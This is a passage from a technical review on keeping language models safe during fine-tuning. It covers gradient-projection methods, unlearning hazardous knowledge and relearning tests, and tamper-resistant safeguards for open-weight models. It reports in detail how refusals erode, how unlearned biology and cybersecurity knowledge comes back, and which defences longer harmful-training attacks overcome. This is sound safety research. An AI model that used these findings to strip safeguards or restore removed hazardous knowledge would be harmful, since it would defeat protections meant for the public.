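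| Chen and colleagues: LLaMA-3.2-3B, maths | 91.4 | 71.8 | 12.1 |
| Liu and colleagues: Llama3-8B, maths | 27.6 | 18.5 | 20.6 |
| Liu and colleagues: Gemma2-9B, maths | 27.3 | 9.5 | 23.3 |

The three teams used different judges, models and learning rates, so results are reliably comparable only within a row. Chen and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate ten times that of Liu and colleagues, who trained all the weights. No experiment shows which difference reversed the ranking. Each team was also promoting its own method. For example, Surgery, which discourages an attention pattern associated with harmful answers, beat both rivals in tests run by the team that proposed it.

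A difference in design may explain part of the gap in the second and third rows. SafeGrad aims to match the original model's behaviour, whereas a strict limit can make the model safer than it was. The two original models already answered 19% and 31% of the harmful requests, so SafeGrad was unlikely to do much better than that. But it missed even its own target on LLaMA-3.2-3B, where its 72% is far worse than the original model's rate.

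### Filtering the data by gradient size

Bach and colleagues choose which examples to train on instead of modifying the updates. They found that examples with large gradients damage safety the most. Many of these have a very short answer, such as a category label, where the original model would have written at length. Learning to answer so briefly requires a large change in the model's output, even though the content is harmless.

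The filter first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. It then computes the gradient of each remaining example and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median length, about a fifth of each batch. The filter needs no safety data.

They fine-tuned three models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the four stages and three random seeds:

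| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients only | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Some of the benefit seems to come from training on less data, since random selection also helped. The KL penalty did almost nothing, which fits the earlier point that it limits all change rather than harmful change specifically. Orthogonal LoRA, which learns each new task in directions at right angles to those used for earlier tasks, came close to the filter. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the spreads (17 points for the filter and 28 for orthogonal LoRA) are too wide to show which did better, though much of that spread reflects differences between the four stages.

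Leaving out examples with large gradients preserves safety better than shrinking those gradients. On Qwen2.5-7B, capping the gradient's length lowered the attack success rate only to 31.2%. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer than keeping the medium ones, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower.

The filter increases the compute required by 51%. These experiments used harmless data, so they do not show how well the filter would work if a customer deliberately uploaded harmful examples. *GradShield* (2026) tests a filter designed for that case. With 90% harmful data, it reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 25%. This is a large improvement, but few providers would want to host a model with the remaining success rate.

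### The curvature argument

Springer and colleagues suggest how harmless data could weaken refusals even when the first update does not conflict with safety training. They argue that later updates shift towards the directions that matter for safety, so checking the first update, or projecting it once, gives false reassurance.

They find these directions with the Fisher information matrix, which CPO also uses, computed here on safe answers. A direction is sensitive if a small move along it changes those answers a lot. Their argument has three conditions:

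- A few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity.
- At the start, the task gradient is almost orthogonal to these directions.
- As training proceeds, the curvature of the task loss turns the task gradient towards them.

Two weights are enough to show what follows. Let x affect the task and y affect safety, with both starting at zero:

task loss = −x − 0.1xy

safety loss = y²

The gradient of the task loss is (−1 − 0.1y, −0.1x). At the start this is (−1, 0), so it has no component along y, and the first update looks perfectly safe. With very small steps, training changes the weights at the rates

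dx/dt = 1 + 0.1y

dy/dt = 0.1x

While y is small, x grows at a rate of about 1, so x ≈ t. Substituting this into the second line gives dy/dt ≈ 0.1t, so y ≈ 0.05t². The safety loss is the square of y, about 0.0025t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by about 2⁴, or 16. The exact values are 0.0025 at t = 1, 0.040 at t = 2 and 0.66 at t = 4.

By contrast, if the task gradient had pushed on y from the start, y would have grown in proportion to t and the safety loss in proportion to t², so doubling the time would multiply the damage by 4. Fourth-power damage is easy to miss early on and then seems sudden. Springer and colleagues suggest that this explains the abrupt safety failures other researchers have seen.

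### What the theorem implies about projection

The theorem applies to plain gradient descent, not to training that projects every update. In the example, removing the y component from every update would keep y at zero and prevent all the damage, even if the program computed the direction only once.

A fixed projection fails if the sensitive directions themselves turn as the weights change. To see this, keep the same task loss but let the safety loss be

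(y − 0.05x²)²

The safe weights now lie on a curve instead of a straight line. At the start, y is still the only sensitive direction, and all three conditions still hold. These are the safety losses at t = 4:

| Training | Safety loss y² | Safety loss (y − 0.05x²)² |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| Projection fixed at the start | 0 | 0.64 |
| Projection recomputed at every step of 0.01 | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |

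On the curve, the fixed projection causes the damage because it holds y at zero while the safe value of y rises to 0.8. The damage again grows with the fourth power of time. The recomputed projection follows the curve, but each finite step still leaves a small error. Unless a safety step corrects that error, steps ten times as long would make the final safety loss about a hundred times as large.

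In the top right cell, training without any projection happens to run along the curve, and the damage grows with roughly the eighth power of time, so the theorem's three conditions do not guarantee fourth-power growth. The gap in the proof is that it treats a leftover error term of order t³ as negligible beside a t⁴ term, although the t³ term is larger for small t. This error term is absent in the first example because the safety loss is exactly quadratic. A version of the theorem in the appendix allows for turning directions, but it requires the bending of the task gradient to outweigh the turning, and the second example does not meet this requirement.

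The argument is still a good reason to be cautious about fixed projections, which several methods use. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a projection matrix computed once on the original model and applied throughout fine-tuning. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does something similar for guard models, which classify requests as harmful or benign. But Gao and colleagues found that a fixed list of safety-critical neurons soon goes out of date, so they re-identify them at regular intervals.

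SafeGrad and SPARD compute the safety gradient at the current weights in every step. Springer and colleagues limit their objection to projections that are not continuously updated, so it does not apply directly to either method. Both remain vulnerable to error within each step, noise from small batches, and any kind of harm that the safety prompts leave out.

### What the experiments support

Springer and colleagues first checked whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix were much larger than the rest. This supports the first condition, but less strongly than it seems, because if each answer contributes one gradient, the matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues for any model. The evidence for concentration is the steep decline within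 those 100.

They then defined an overlap score, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary datasets. He and colleagues had selected 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples for the damage they do. Those examples raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's harm score from 1.11 to 3.70, but their overlap score did not stand out from those of the ordinary datasets.

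The score did not track harm under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which a Fisher matrix from the original model does not include. This is a serious limitation because many people fine-tune open models with LoRA.

Neither experiment tests the distinctive part of the theory. A high overlap score shows that the weights moved in a sensitive direction, but not whether curvature bent them that way or the task gradient pointed there from the start. Springer and colleagues did not measure the strength of the bending, which they say takes too much compute for large models, and they did not plot harm against training time to check whether it grows with the fourth power. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) comes closer by tracking the weights of Qwen3-8B at every step of fine-tuning on Dolly. The weights drifted cumulatively along directions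 associated with danger while the safety score fell from about 5 to below 1, but this does not establish what caused the drift.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about methods that protect a fixed set of directions, by disputing that safety has separate directions to protect. If the paper is right, blocking the sensitive directions would also block some ordinary learning.

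### What to recompute and what to monitor

The safety gradient is the most important quantity to recompute, using the current weights and at every step if the compute budget allows. If the method uses a subspace or a list of neurons, the developer can recompute that subspace or list at intervals and measure how much it has changed each time. A large change means the intervals are too long.

The cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients is only worth recording before the projection. The projection removes any conflict between them, so afterwards the similarity is never negative and a plot of it looks reassuring in every run.

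Tracking the total damage is also necessary, since many small errors can add up while each step looks safe. The simplest way is to measure the safety loss on prompts not used in training, and to stop or return to an earlier checkpoint when that loss passes a limit. Chen and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the original model's average safety loss. If that model is already less safe than it should be, the limit has to be stricter.

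Measuring safety loss at checkpoints whose step counts double, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200, gives some idea of why it rises. If the rise roughly quadruples with each doubling, the task gradient probably opposes safety directly. Growth closer to sixteenfold would fit the curvature argument. The comparison works only early in training and at a constant learning rate, and noise may well hide the difference.

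Under LoRA, the overlap score cannot replace testing the model's answers. Even with full fine-tuning, it can only supplement such tests, because it missed the Alpaca examples.

Learning rate is worth testing separately because it affects both safety and task performance. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on 10% harmful data at learning rates of 0.0000005, 0.000005 and 0.00005. As the rate increased, unsafe answers rose from 14.8% to 27.6% and then 43.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from 14.6% to 18.5% and then 22.7% with SafeGrad. The lowest rate was the safest, but with SafeGrad it also cut maths accuracy from 65.3% to 27.7%, so the model may not learn the task at the safest setting.

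Finally, the test set must be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose the original model answers 2% of harmful requests and fine-tuning doubles this to 4%. A developer who tests each model on a separate random sample needs about 1,100 prompts per model for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 prompts each, the expected result is two harmful answers against four, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

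## Unlearning an ability and testing whether it comes back

Safety training and filters try to block unsafe behaviour but leave the model capable of it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge or skill that the behaviour needs, so that no constraint has to stay in force. In the one-weight problem, a constraint holds x at 1, but the loss still falls at a rate of 4 beyond that limit. Successful unlearning would flatten that slope, so later training would have no gradient pushing x past the limit.

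A model that fails every question about a subject may still have the knowledge in its weights. Researchers use relearning tests to find out.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the reference model

The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result as the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch without the forget set. Unlearning is meant to match that model's outputs with a small fraction of the compute.

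This definition works well for unlearning particular documents. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The facts appear nowhere else, so retraining without some of the authors gives a reference model that has never seen the facts about them.

Removing an ability is harder to define than removing the influence of particular documents. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses this distinction to interpret benchmarks. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions, and the documents it provides for unlearning are only a sample of the writing on these subjects. A model retrained without those documents would learn much of the same material from others. The right reference is a model trained without any text on the subject, which is far more expensive to produce.

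Ren and colleagues also classify methods by whether their designers intend to remove the knowledge from the weights or only suppress it in the output. Suppression may be enough for a company that hosts its own model and controls all further training, but not for an open-weight model if anyone can train the suppression away.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Its loss is

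L_GA = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Lowering this loss makes the forgotten answers less likely.

The loss has no minimum, because the logarithm falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Suppose the answer is a single token whose probability p is the logistic function of a score z. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. The gradient is therefore largest after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the resulting updates damage whatever else depends on the same weights.

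The usual remedy is to add a retain loss with a fixed weight. This can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set or the KL divergence from the original model's answers. Such a sum has the weaknesses of any fixed penalty, and the two gradients often conflict. Ren and colleagues describe one method, NGDiff, that steps against the vector

g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖

where g_r and g_f are the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the retain and forget sets. The inner product of this vector with g_r is ‖g_r‖(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the two gradients. That is never negative, and the inner product with g_f is never positive. To first order, then, a step never makes the model worse on the retain set or better on the forget set.

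Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows gradient ascent down as the answer becomes less likely. Its loss for one answer can be written as

L_NPO = (2/β)·log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

where π_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a constant, often 0.1. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, multiplied by

w = 2q/(1 + q), with q = (π/π_ref)^β

At the start q is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods take the same step. If the answer has 100 tokens and the probability of each falls by 39%, the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of e⁵⁰, q falls to 0.007 and w falls to 0.013. Training has then almost stopped lowering that answer's probability, although w never reaches zero.

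### How representation misdirection works

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For every token of a forget document, it minimises

‖h − c·u‖²

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets the length of the target. For retain documents, it minimises the distance between the hidden state and the one the original model produces. After training, text on the forgotten subject leads to a hidden state with little connection to its meaning, and the later layers have nothing useful to work with.

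A random direction is unlikely to align closely with any given concept in the model. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on this alignment in *Beyond forgetting*. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, there is at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine similarity is between −0.05 and 0.05. The direction has to stay fixed throughout training, because if the program draws a new one at every step, the hidden states end up close to where they started.

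Dang and colleagues also tested whether the direction matters, using a variant that adds the target vector to the original hidden state. On Zephyr-7B, a random direction cut WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, about chance. A direction associated with truthful answers cut it to 28.2% and raised accuracy on one test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%. Forgetting seems to depend much more on how far the hidden states move than on the direction they move in.

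RMU may not remove any knowledge, because its objective is satisfied once the hidden states at one layer are wrong, whether or not the weights that store the knowledge have changed. Ren and colleagues therefore class RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal.

### Unlearning as a constrained problem: PDU and BLADE

Instead of adding the forget and retain losses with a fixed weight, a developer can set a limit on one of them:

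minimise the forget loss, subject to retain loss ≤ ε

Unlearning reverses the roles of objective and constraint in safe reinforcement learning. Forgetting is the objective, and the constraint protects the model's usefulness. A method can satisfy this constraint perfectly and still leave much of the unsafe ability in place, because the formula doesn't limit how much of it remains.

PDU, which Entesari and colleagues introduced in 2025, solves the problem with a Lagrangian multiplier that rises and falls at the same rate. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, report that its retain loss oscillates repeatedly, as one would expect from the earlier analysis of such multipliers. Their own method, BLADE, trains only LoRA matrices, and each round goes as follows:

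1. The program takes three ordinary training steps on the retain set, to repair damage from the previous round.
2. It computes the forget loss, which is positive only for tokens where the model is still too certain what comes next.
3. It measures the retain loss on a new batch and finds the excess r, the retain loss minus ε. It then takes one small step to lower the forget loss plus λr, with an additional quadratic penalty if r is positive.
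4. It updates the multiplier λ. An excess of 0.5 raises it by 0.05, but slack of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.005.

The forget loss in the second step fixes the problem with gradient ascent because its gradient is zero once the entropy of the model's prediction reaches 70% of the maximum. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 1,400 tokens.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe the protection from the multiplier as permanent after a violation, but their rule lets the multiplier fall at a tenth of the speed at which it rises. The multiplier therefore holds steady only if total violations equal a tenth of total slack, rather than all of it as under the plain rule. This is useful because it keeps the retain loss below the limit for most of training.

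The limit, ε, varies a lot between benchmarks. On TOFU, it is 0.85 times the starting retain loss, so the model has to improve on the retained data. On MUSE, a benchmark for removing books and news articles, it is 3.2 times the starting retain loss, which lets that loss more than triple.

These are average results over five seeds for Llama-3.2-1B, after unlearning a tenth of TOFU:

| Model | Utility on other questions | Probability of forgotten answers | Word overlap with forgotten answers |
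|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| PDU | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, while the two constrained methods, PDU and BLADE, kept it as useful as the retrained model. But both give the forgotten answers far less probability than the retrained model, which never saw them. This raises the benchmark's combined score, so BLADE scores 0.803 and the retrained model 0.677, although Ren and colleagues define the retrained model as the ideal. BLADE sometimes answers forgotten questions with meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that an obvious non-answer is safer than a plausible wrong answer. That is reasonable for hazardous knowledge, but the meaningless tokens also show an outsider which subjects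 the developer tried to remove.

Of the parts of BLADE removed in a test on the *Harry Potter* books, the constraint mattered most. Removing the constraint's multiplier and quadratic penalty lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.658 to 0.092, while removing the repair steps lowered it only to 0.631.

PDU had a better combined score than BLADE on the news articles, 0.577 against 0.544. But its score fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, and to about 0.02 after two unlearning requests in a row. BLADE stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in all these conditions. Both sets of results come from the BLADE paper, so the comparison depends partly on how well PDU was tuned there.

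Neither BLADE nor PDU kept the models from relearning what they had unlearned. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the TOFU forget set for one pass, with one seed. Averaged over two model sizes and three forget sets, the combined score fell by 69% for BLADE, from about 0.82 to about 0.25, and by 61% for PDU. If BLADE's utility stayed near 0.6, the probability of the forgotten answers and the word overlap must both have risen to around 0.8.

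They suggest that BLADE moves the weights just far enough to hide the forgotten answers. The forget loss is designed to do this, since it stops changing the weights as soon as each token is uncertain enough. Training only LoRA matrices also carries a practical risk, because a developer who published them separately from the main weights would be publishing the original model too.

### What a fair relearning test needs

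The BLADE test trained the models on the same questions it used to measure them. Any capable model can learn new facts this way, so the test can't separate what the models had retained from what they learned afresh. The retrained model is the natural control, because everything it gains from the same fine-tuning must be new.

Suppose the original model scores 70%, and the unlearned and retrained models both score 30%. After identical fine-tuning, the unlearned model scores 65% and the retrained model scores 40%. About ten points of the unlearned model's 35-point gain can come from fresh learning. The other 25 are evidence that the knowledge was still in its weights.

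If no retrained model exists, a careful choice of data can still help distinguish retained knowledge from new learning. Deeb and Roger proposed in 2024 to split the forget set into two parts, T and V, that reveal as little as possible about each other. The developer trains the model to unlearn both, fine-tunes it on T and tests it on V. One of their datasets contains questions about the years of twentieth-century events. Knowing when one event happened barely helps a model infer when another did, so a large gain on V suggests that the model had retained the facts. It is harder to keep the two parts independent in connected subjects such as biology, where one fact can help a model infer another.

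The length of training can also distort the comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies two such problems in BLUR, a benchmark that compared relearning datasets after one pass through each. The datasets differed in size, so the larger ones got more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the datasets' ranking depended on when training stopped. Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps, tested the model after each step and reported the highest score.

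Taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates recovery a little, so the control model's score should be picked the same way. The test should also cover several training strengths and continue until the curves level off, because a single short run can show that unlearning failed but not that it will last.

To avoid mistaking a low recovery figure for success, the tester should also confirm that the ability disappeared before relearning began and that the model still works on unrelated tasks.

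### What returned on Llama-3.1-8B

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and put 11 of the resulting models through a relearning test. They fine-tuned each one on the same few dozen forget documents with the same settings, then repeated the WMDP questions. The original model scored 69.8% in biology, 44.2% in cybersecurity and 65.7% on questions about other subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

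| Method | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: relearned | Other subjects: unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 25.9 | 44.1 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 25.6 | 44.2 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 27.6 | 42.9 | 62.9 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 27.3 | 42.5 | 60.8 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 39.3 | 45.3 | 64.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.8 |
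| LoKU with FILA | 23.4 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.3 |
| RSV | 70.5 | 70.5 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 65.7 |

With RMU, accuracy recovered by 27 points, averaged over the two subjects. With adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of the original hidden state, it recovered by 30, mostly because more had been suppressed. With DPO, it recovered by only 6 points, but it had fallen by only 5. The share of lost accuracy that returned is more informative than the number of points, and it was at least 95% for each of the first five methods in the table.

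Whether a method was meant to remove knowledge (NPO) or suppress it (RMU) made no visible difference, as both lost nearly all of their effect.

The models trained with gradient ascent and with LoKU plus FILA regained about a point or less, but their accuracy on other subjects had also fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing. RSV had not removed any of the ability, so there was none to regain. None of the 11 models combined lasting forgetting with normal performance on other subjects.

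A model may keep the knowledge targeted by unlearning even when unlearning badly damages its other abilities. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent cut accuracy on other subjects to 26%, yet relearning restored 17 points on the unlearned subjects. On Qwen3-32B, most methods barely changed the WMDP scores, so the tiny recoveries after relearning don't show whether the unlearning was robust.

This experiment had no retrained control and used only one training strength, but the models are unlikely to have learned the subjects anew. The biology and cybersecurity tests contain 3,260 questions, far more than a few dozen documents could cover. The five models also returned to almost exactly the original accuracy from different starting points, which there would be no reason to expect if they were learning the subjects from scratch.

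RMU had also cut accuracy from 77.5% to 60.0% on related biology questions that the model was meant to still answer well, and relearning brought it back to 77.5%. This would make sense if RMU had blocked access to a whole area of knowledge and the fine-tuning removed the block.

Ataee and Triantafillou looked for an internal measure that would predict recovery without a relearning test. They measured how much unlearning changed the Fisher information, which is how sensitive the loss is to each weight, on forget documents. Models with larger changes tended to regain more (a rank correlation of 0.65). This may be partly because they had more to regain. Either way, a large change inside the model is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

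### Can harmless text bring forgotten content back?

All the tests described so far used data from the forget set. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning on unrelated material, as an ordinary customer might do, restores forgotten content. BLUR concluded in 2025 that text about the forgotten subject restores it and unrelated text does so much less. Yoon and colleagues reran the comparison more fairly, and most of that difference disappeared. In one case, Latin filler text restored forgotten *Harry Potter* content about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

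Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the text matters more than its topic. They tested this on TOFU by making Llama-2-7B unlearn ten invented authors, and then asking for the authors' full names. A typical question gives an author's place and date of birth and asks for the name. They compared two relearning datasets:

- The first contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where each was born. These questions included the authors' names.
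- The second contained questions in the same form as the test, asking for full names, but about different authors.

The second dataset restored more of the forgotten names than the first with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the first dataset restored no names, even after many steps, while relearning on the second restored some after a few updates. The model can't have learned those names from the second dataset, because they were invented and the dataset, which was about other people, contained none of them.

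They explain the result by comparing two parts of each answer. Most of the answer is a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and only the name is secret. During unlearning, the loss on the template rose faster than the loss on the name. The model had mainly learned not to begin that kind of answer. Training on similar questions restored the template, and the model then produced the name again.

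The TOFU evidence is strong for this kind of question, but the link to syntax is weaker elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. On the *Harry Potter* benchmark, the three relearning datasets scored between 0.177 and 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Latin filler scored 0.182. Since Latin filler shares almost no syntax with English questions, these scores are probably close to the minimum for any two texts. They fit the theory, but they don't explain why training on filler brings back any of the unlearned material.

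The theory could reconcile some of the conflicting results. Deeb and Roger found that a model regained unlearned business knowledge after training on chemistry questions, which had the same format because both subjects came from the same multiple-choice exam. The theory would also fit a study in which unrelated samples did not revive forgotten content, provided the samples looked different from the forgotten questions. It implies that a company offering fine-tuning has to test the model again afterwards, as well as check customers' data for forbidden topics.

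As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues rewrite the forget questions in many forms before unlearning, so that suppressing one template no longer lowers the probability of every answer. This cut the similarity between the forget questions and the second relearning dataset from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, no names came back.

Unlearning the rewritten questions also did less damage to the model's knowledge of authors it was meant to remember. Its answers about them had an overlap of 0.41 with the correct ones, compared with 0.10 after unlearning the original questions. But 0.41 is still low, and much of the improvement comes from needing fewer unlearning steps. A developer should therefore measure usefulness and recovery on the same version of the model, since the version that resists relearning may have been trained for longer.

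### Why unlearning is easy to undo

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded hidden activations in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along a few dominant components, which accounted for most of the variation, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components were smaller, but relearning reversed less of them.

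Using a linear approximation of training, they derive how much of a change relearning reverses:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant component, it has reversed only 2.3% along the minor one.

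Dominant components recover quickly because they carry patterns that many texts share, so almost any sample of the forget set is enough to restore them. Yoon and colleagues found something similar with answer templates, which are also patterns that many examples share.

Minor-component unlearning (MCU) uses this difference. Before computing the unlearning loss, the program removes the dominant part of each hidden state:

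P(h) = h − Σₖ ⟨h, vₖ⟩vₖ

The vectors vₖ are the average direction of the hidden states and the largest principal components. The main WMDP tests use between 8 and 32 of these vectors in total. The program then applies an existing method, such as RMU, to P(h) instead of h. Training can no longer lower the loss by changing the dominant components directly, so more of the change goes into the minor ones.

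### How much minor-component unlearning helps

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning on 80% of the forget set and testing on the rest. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains some of the model's internal outputs to be at right angles to the original ones. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

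| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Cybersecurity: relearned | Biology: unlearned | Biology: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
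| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The last combination is much more robust than anything in Ataee and Triantafillou's test. In cybersecurity it regained 18% of the accuracy it had lost, compared with 90% for RMU. It also kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 64.7% against 65.1% for the original model.

Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered the relearned accuracy by 19 points in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, and adding MCU lowered it by a further 6 and 3 points. Without CIR, MCU improved the results by 1 to 4 points. MCU had a larger effect on the dataset of historical dates, where it cut RMU's relearned accuracy from 64.3% to 54.9%.

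Relearned accuracy is a fairer measure than the gap between the unlearned and relearned scores, which Xiao and colleagues emphasise and which makes MCU look better than it should. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR reduced this gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. Half of that reduction came from a rise in the score before relearning, from 20.2% to 25.9%, which is not an improvement in robustness because 20.2% is below the level of guessing.

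A separate test supports their explanation. Removing the dominant components from the loss lowered relearned accuracy in cybersecurity from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of middle-ranking components or random directions left it almost unchanged, at 36.9% and 37.6%.

However, the method can be sensitive to its settings. In biology, removing only two components gave a relearned accuracy of 36.7%, worse than not using MCU at all, while removing 4 to 32 gave 24.2% to 26.4%. Leaving out the average direction also made the result worse, at 35.4%. A developer would need to choose these settings using relearning tests, then run a fresh test on facts not used to choose them. Sharpness-aware unlearning, a rival approach that seeks weights where small changes have little effect, gave inconsistent gains in the same experiments.

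The formula also predicts slower recovery, not permanent forgetting. A minor component with a hundredth of the variance needs 100 times as many steps to recover by the same amount. Xiao and colleagues also argue that updates along minor components largely cancel out across examples, so even unlimited training would not reliably restore them. Both arguments rest on approximations that become less accurate as the weights move further, and someone with a copy of the weights can keep training for as long as they like.

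## Safeguards built in before a model's weights are released

After a developer publishes a model's weights, people who train the model further don't have to keep any constraint in place. They choose the data, the loss and when to stop, and they may want the unsafe behaviour. The developer can add safeguards only before release. Tamper resistance depends on how much training it takes to remove those safeguards and how useful the model is afterwards.

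An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can be designed to prevent either. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, divide fifteen recent methods this way. Twelve are meant to stop the model from learning to give harmful answers. The other three let it learn this, but are meant to make its general ability collapse in the process.

### Four ways to prepare a model for harmful training

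Every method keeps an ordinary loss L(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights, that trains the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. The methods differ in what they add.

One design makes the model robust to small changes in its weights or activations. Training minimises the highest value of the loss L(θ + δ) over all changes δ in a chosen set, such as those below a certain size. Vaccine applies the changes to the activations and trains the model to refuse despite them.

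Another design removes harmful information from the activations, so that later training has less of it to use. RepNoise raises the loss on harmful answers and pushes their activations towards random noise, much as RMU pushes activations towards a random direction.

A developer can also simulate an attack during training. The loss becomes

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ′ is the set of weights after the simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer does not want to find there. Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalises the resulting drop in the loss on harmful answers. TAR simulates many steps.

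The remaining design makes the model lose general ability when an attacker trains it to give harmful answers. SEAM does this by training the model so that the gradients of the harmful loss and the general loss point in opposite directions. But unless the two gradients are exactly opposite, some direction still lowers both losses, and the developer sets the angle between the gradients only at the released weights.

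Zloczower and colleagues argue that a longer attack may move the weights beyond what any of the four designs prepares for. One design covers only changes up to a certain size, another relies on the model's current activations, a third uses a short simulated attack, and the fourth depends on a link between gradients that training can undo.

This could happen when a defence weakens the harmful gradient, which is roughly what Booster's penalty does. For example, suppose the harmful loss is −x²/2 for a single weight x, so its slope gets steeper as x moves away from zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step multiplies x by 1.1. Starting from x = 0.1, the attack passes x = 1 after 25 steps. Starting from x = 0.001 makes the initial gradient 100 times weaker, but the attack still passes x = 1 after 73 steps. Real losses need not have this shape, and Zloczower and colleagues offer a plateau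 like the one near x = 0 only as one possible mechanism.

### What happened in 72 longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested the argument by building six of the defences into four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning are designed to make the model robust to small changes. Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack. SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, so that undoing this training should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

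They then fine-tuned every defended model on harmful answers at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs, and trained the undefended models the same way. At 21 points in each run, an automatic judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1 for how useful they were to the harmful request.

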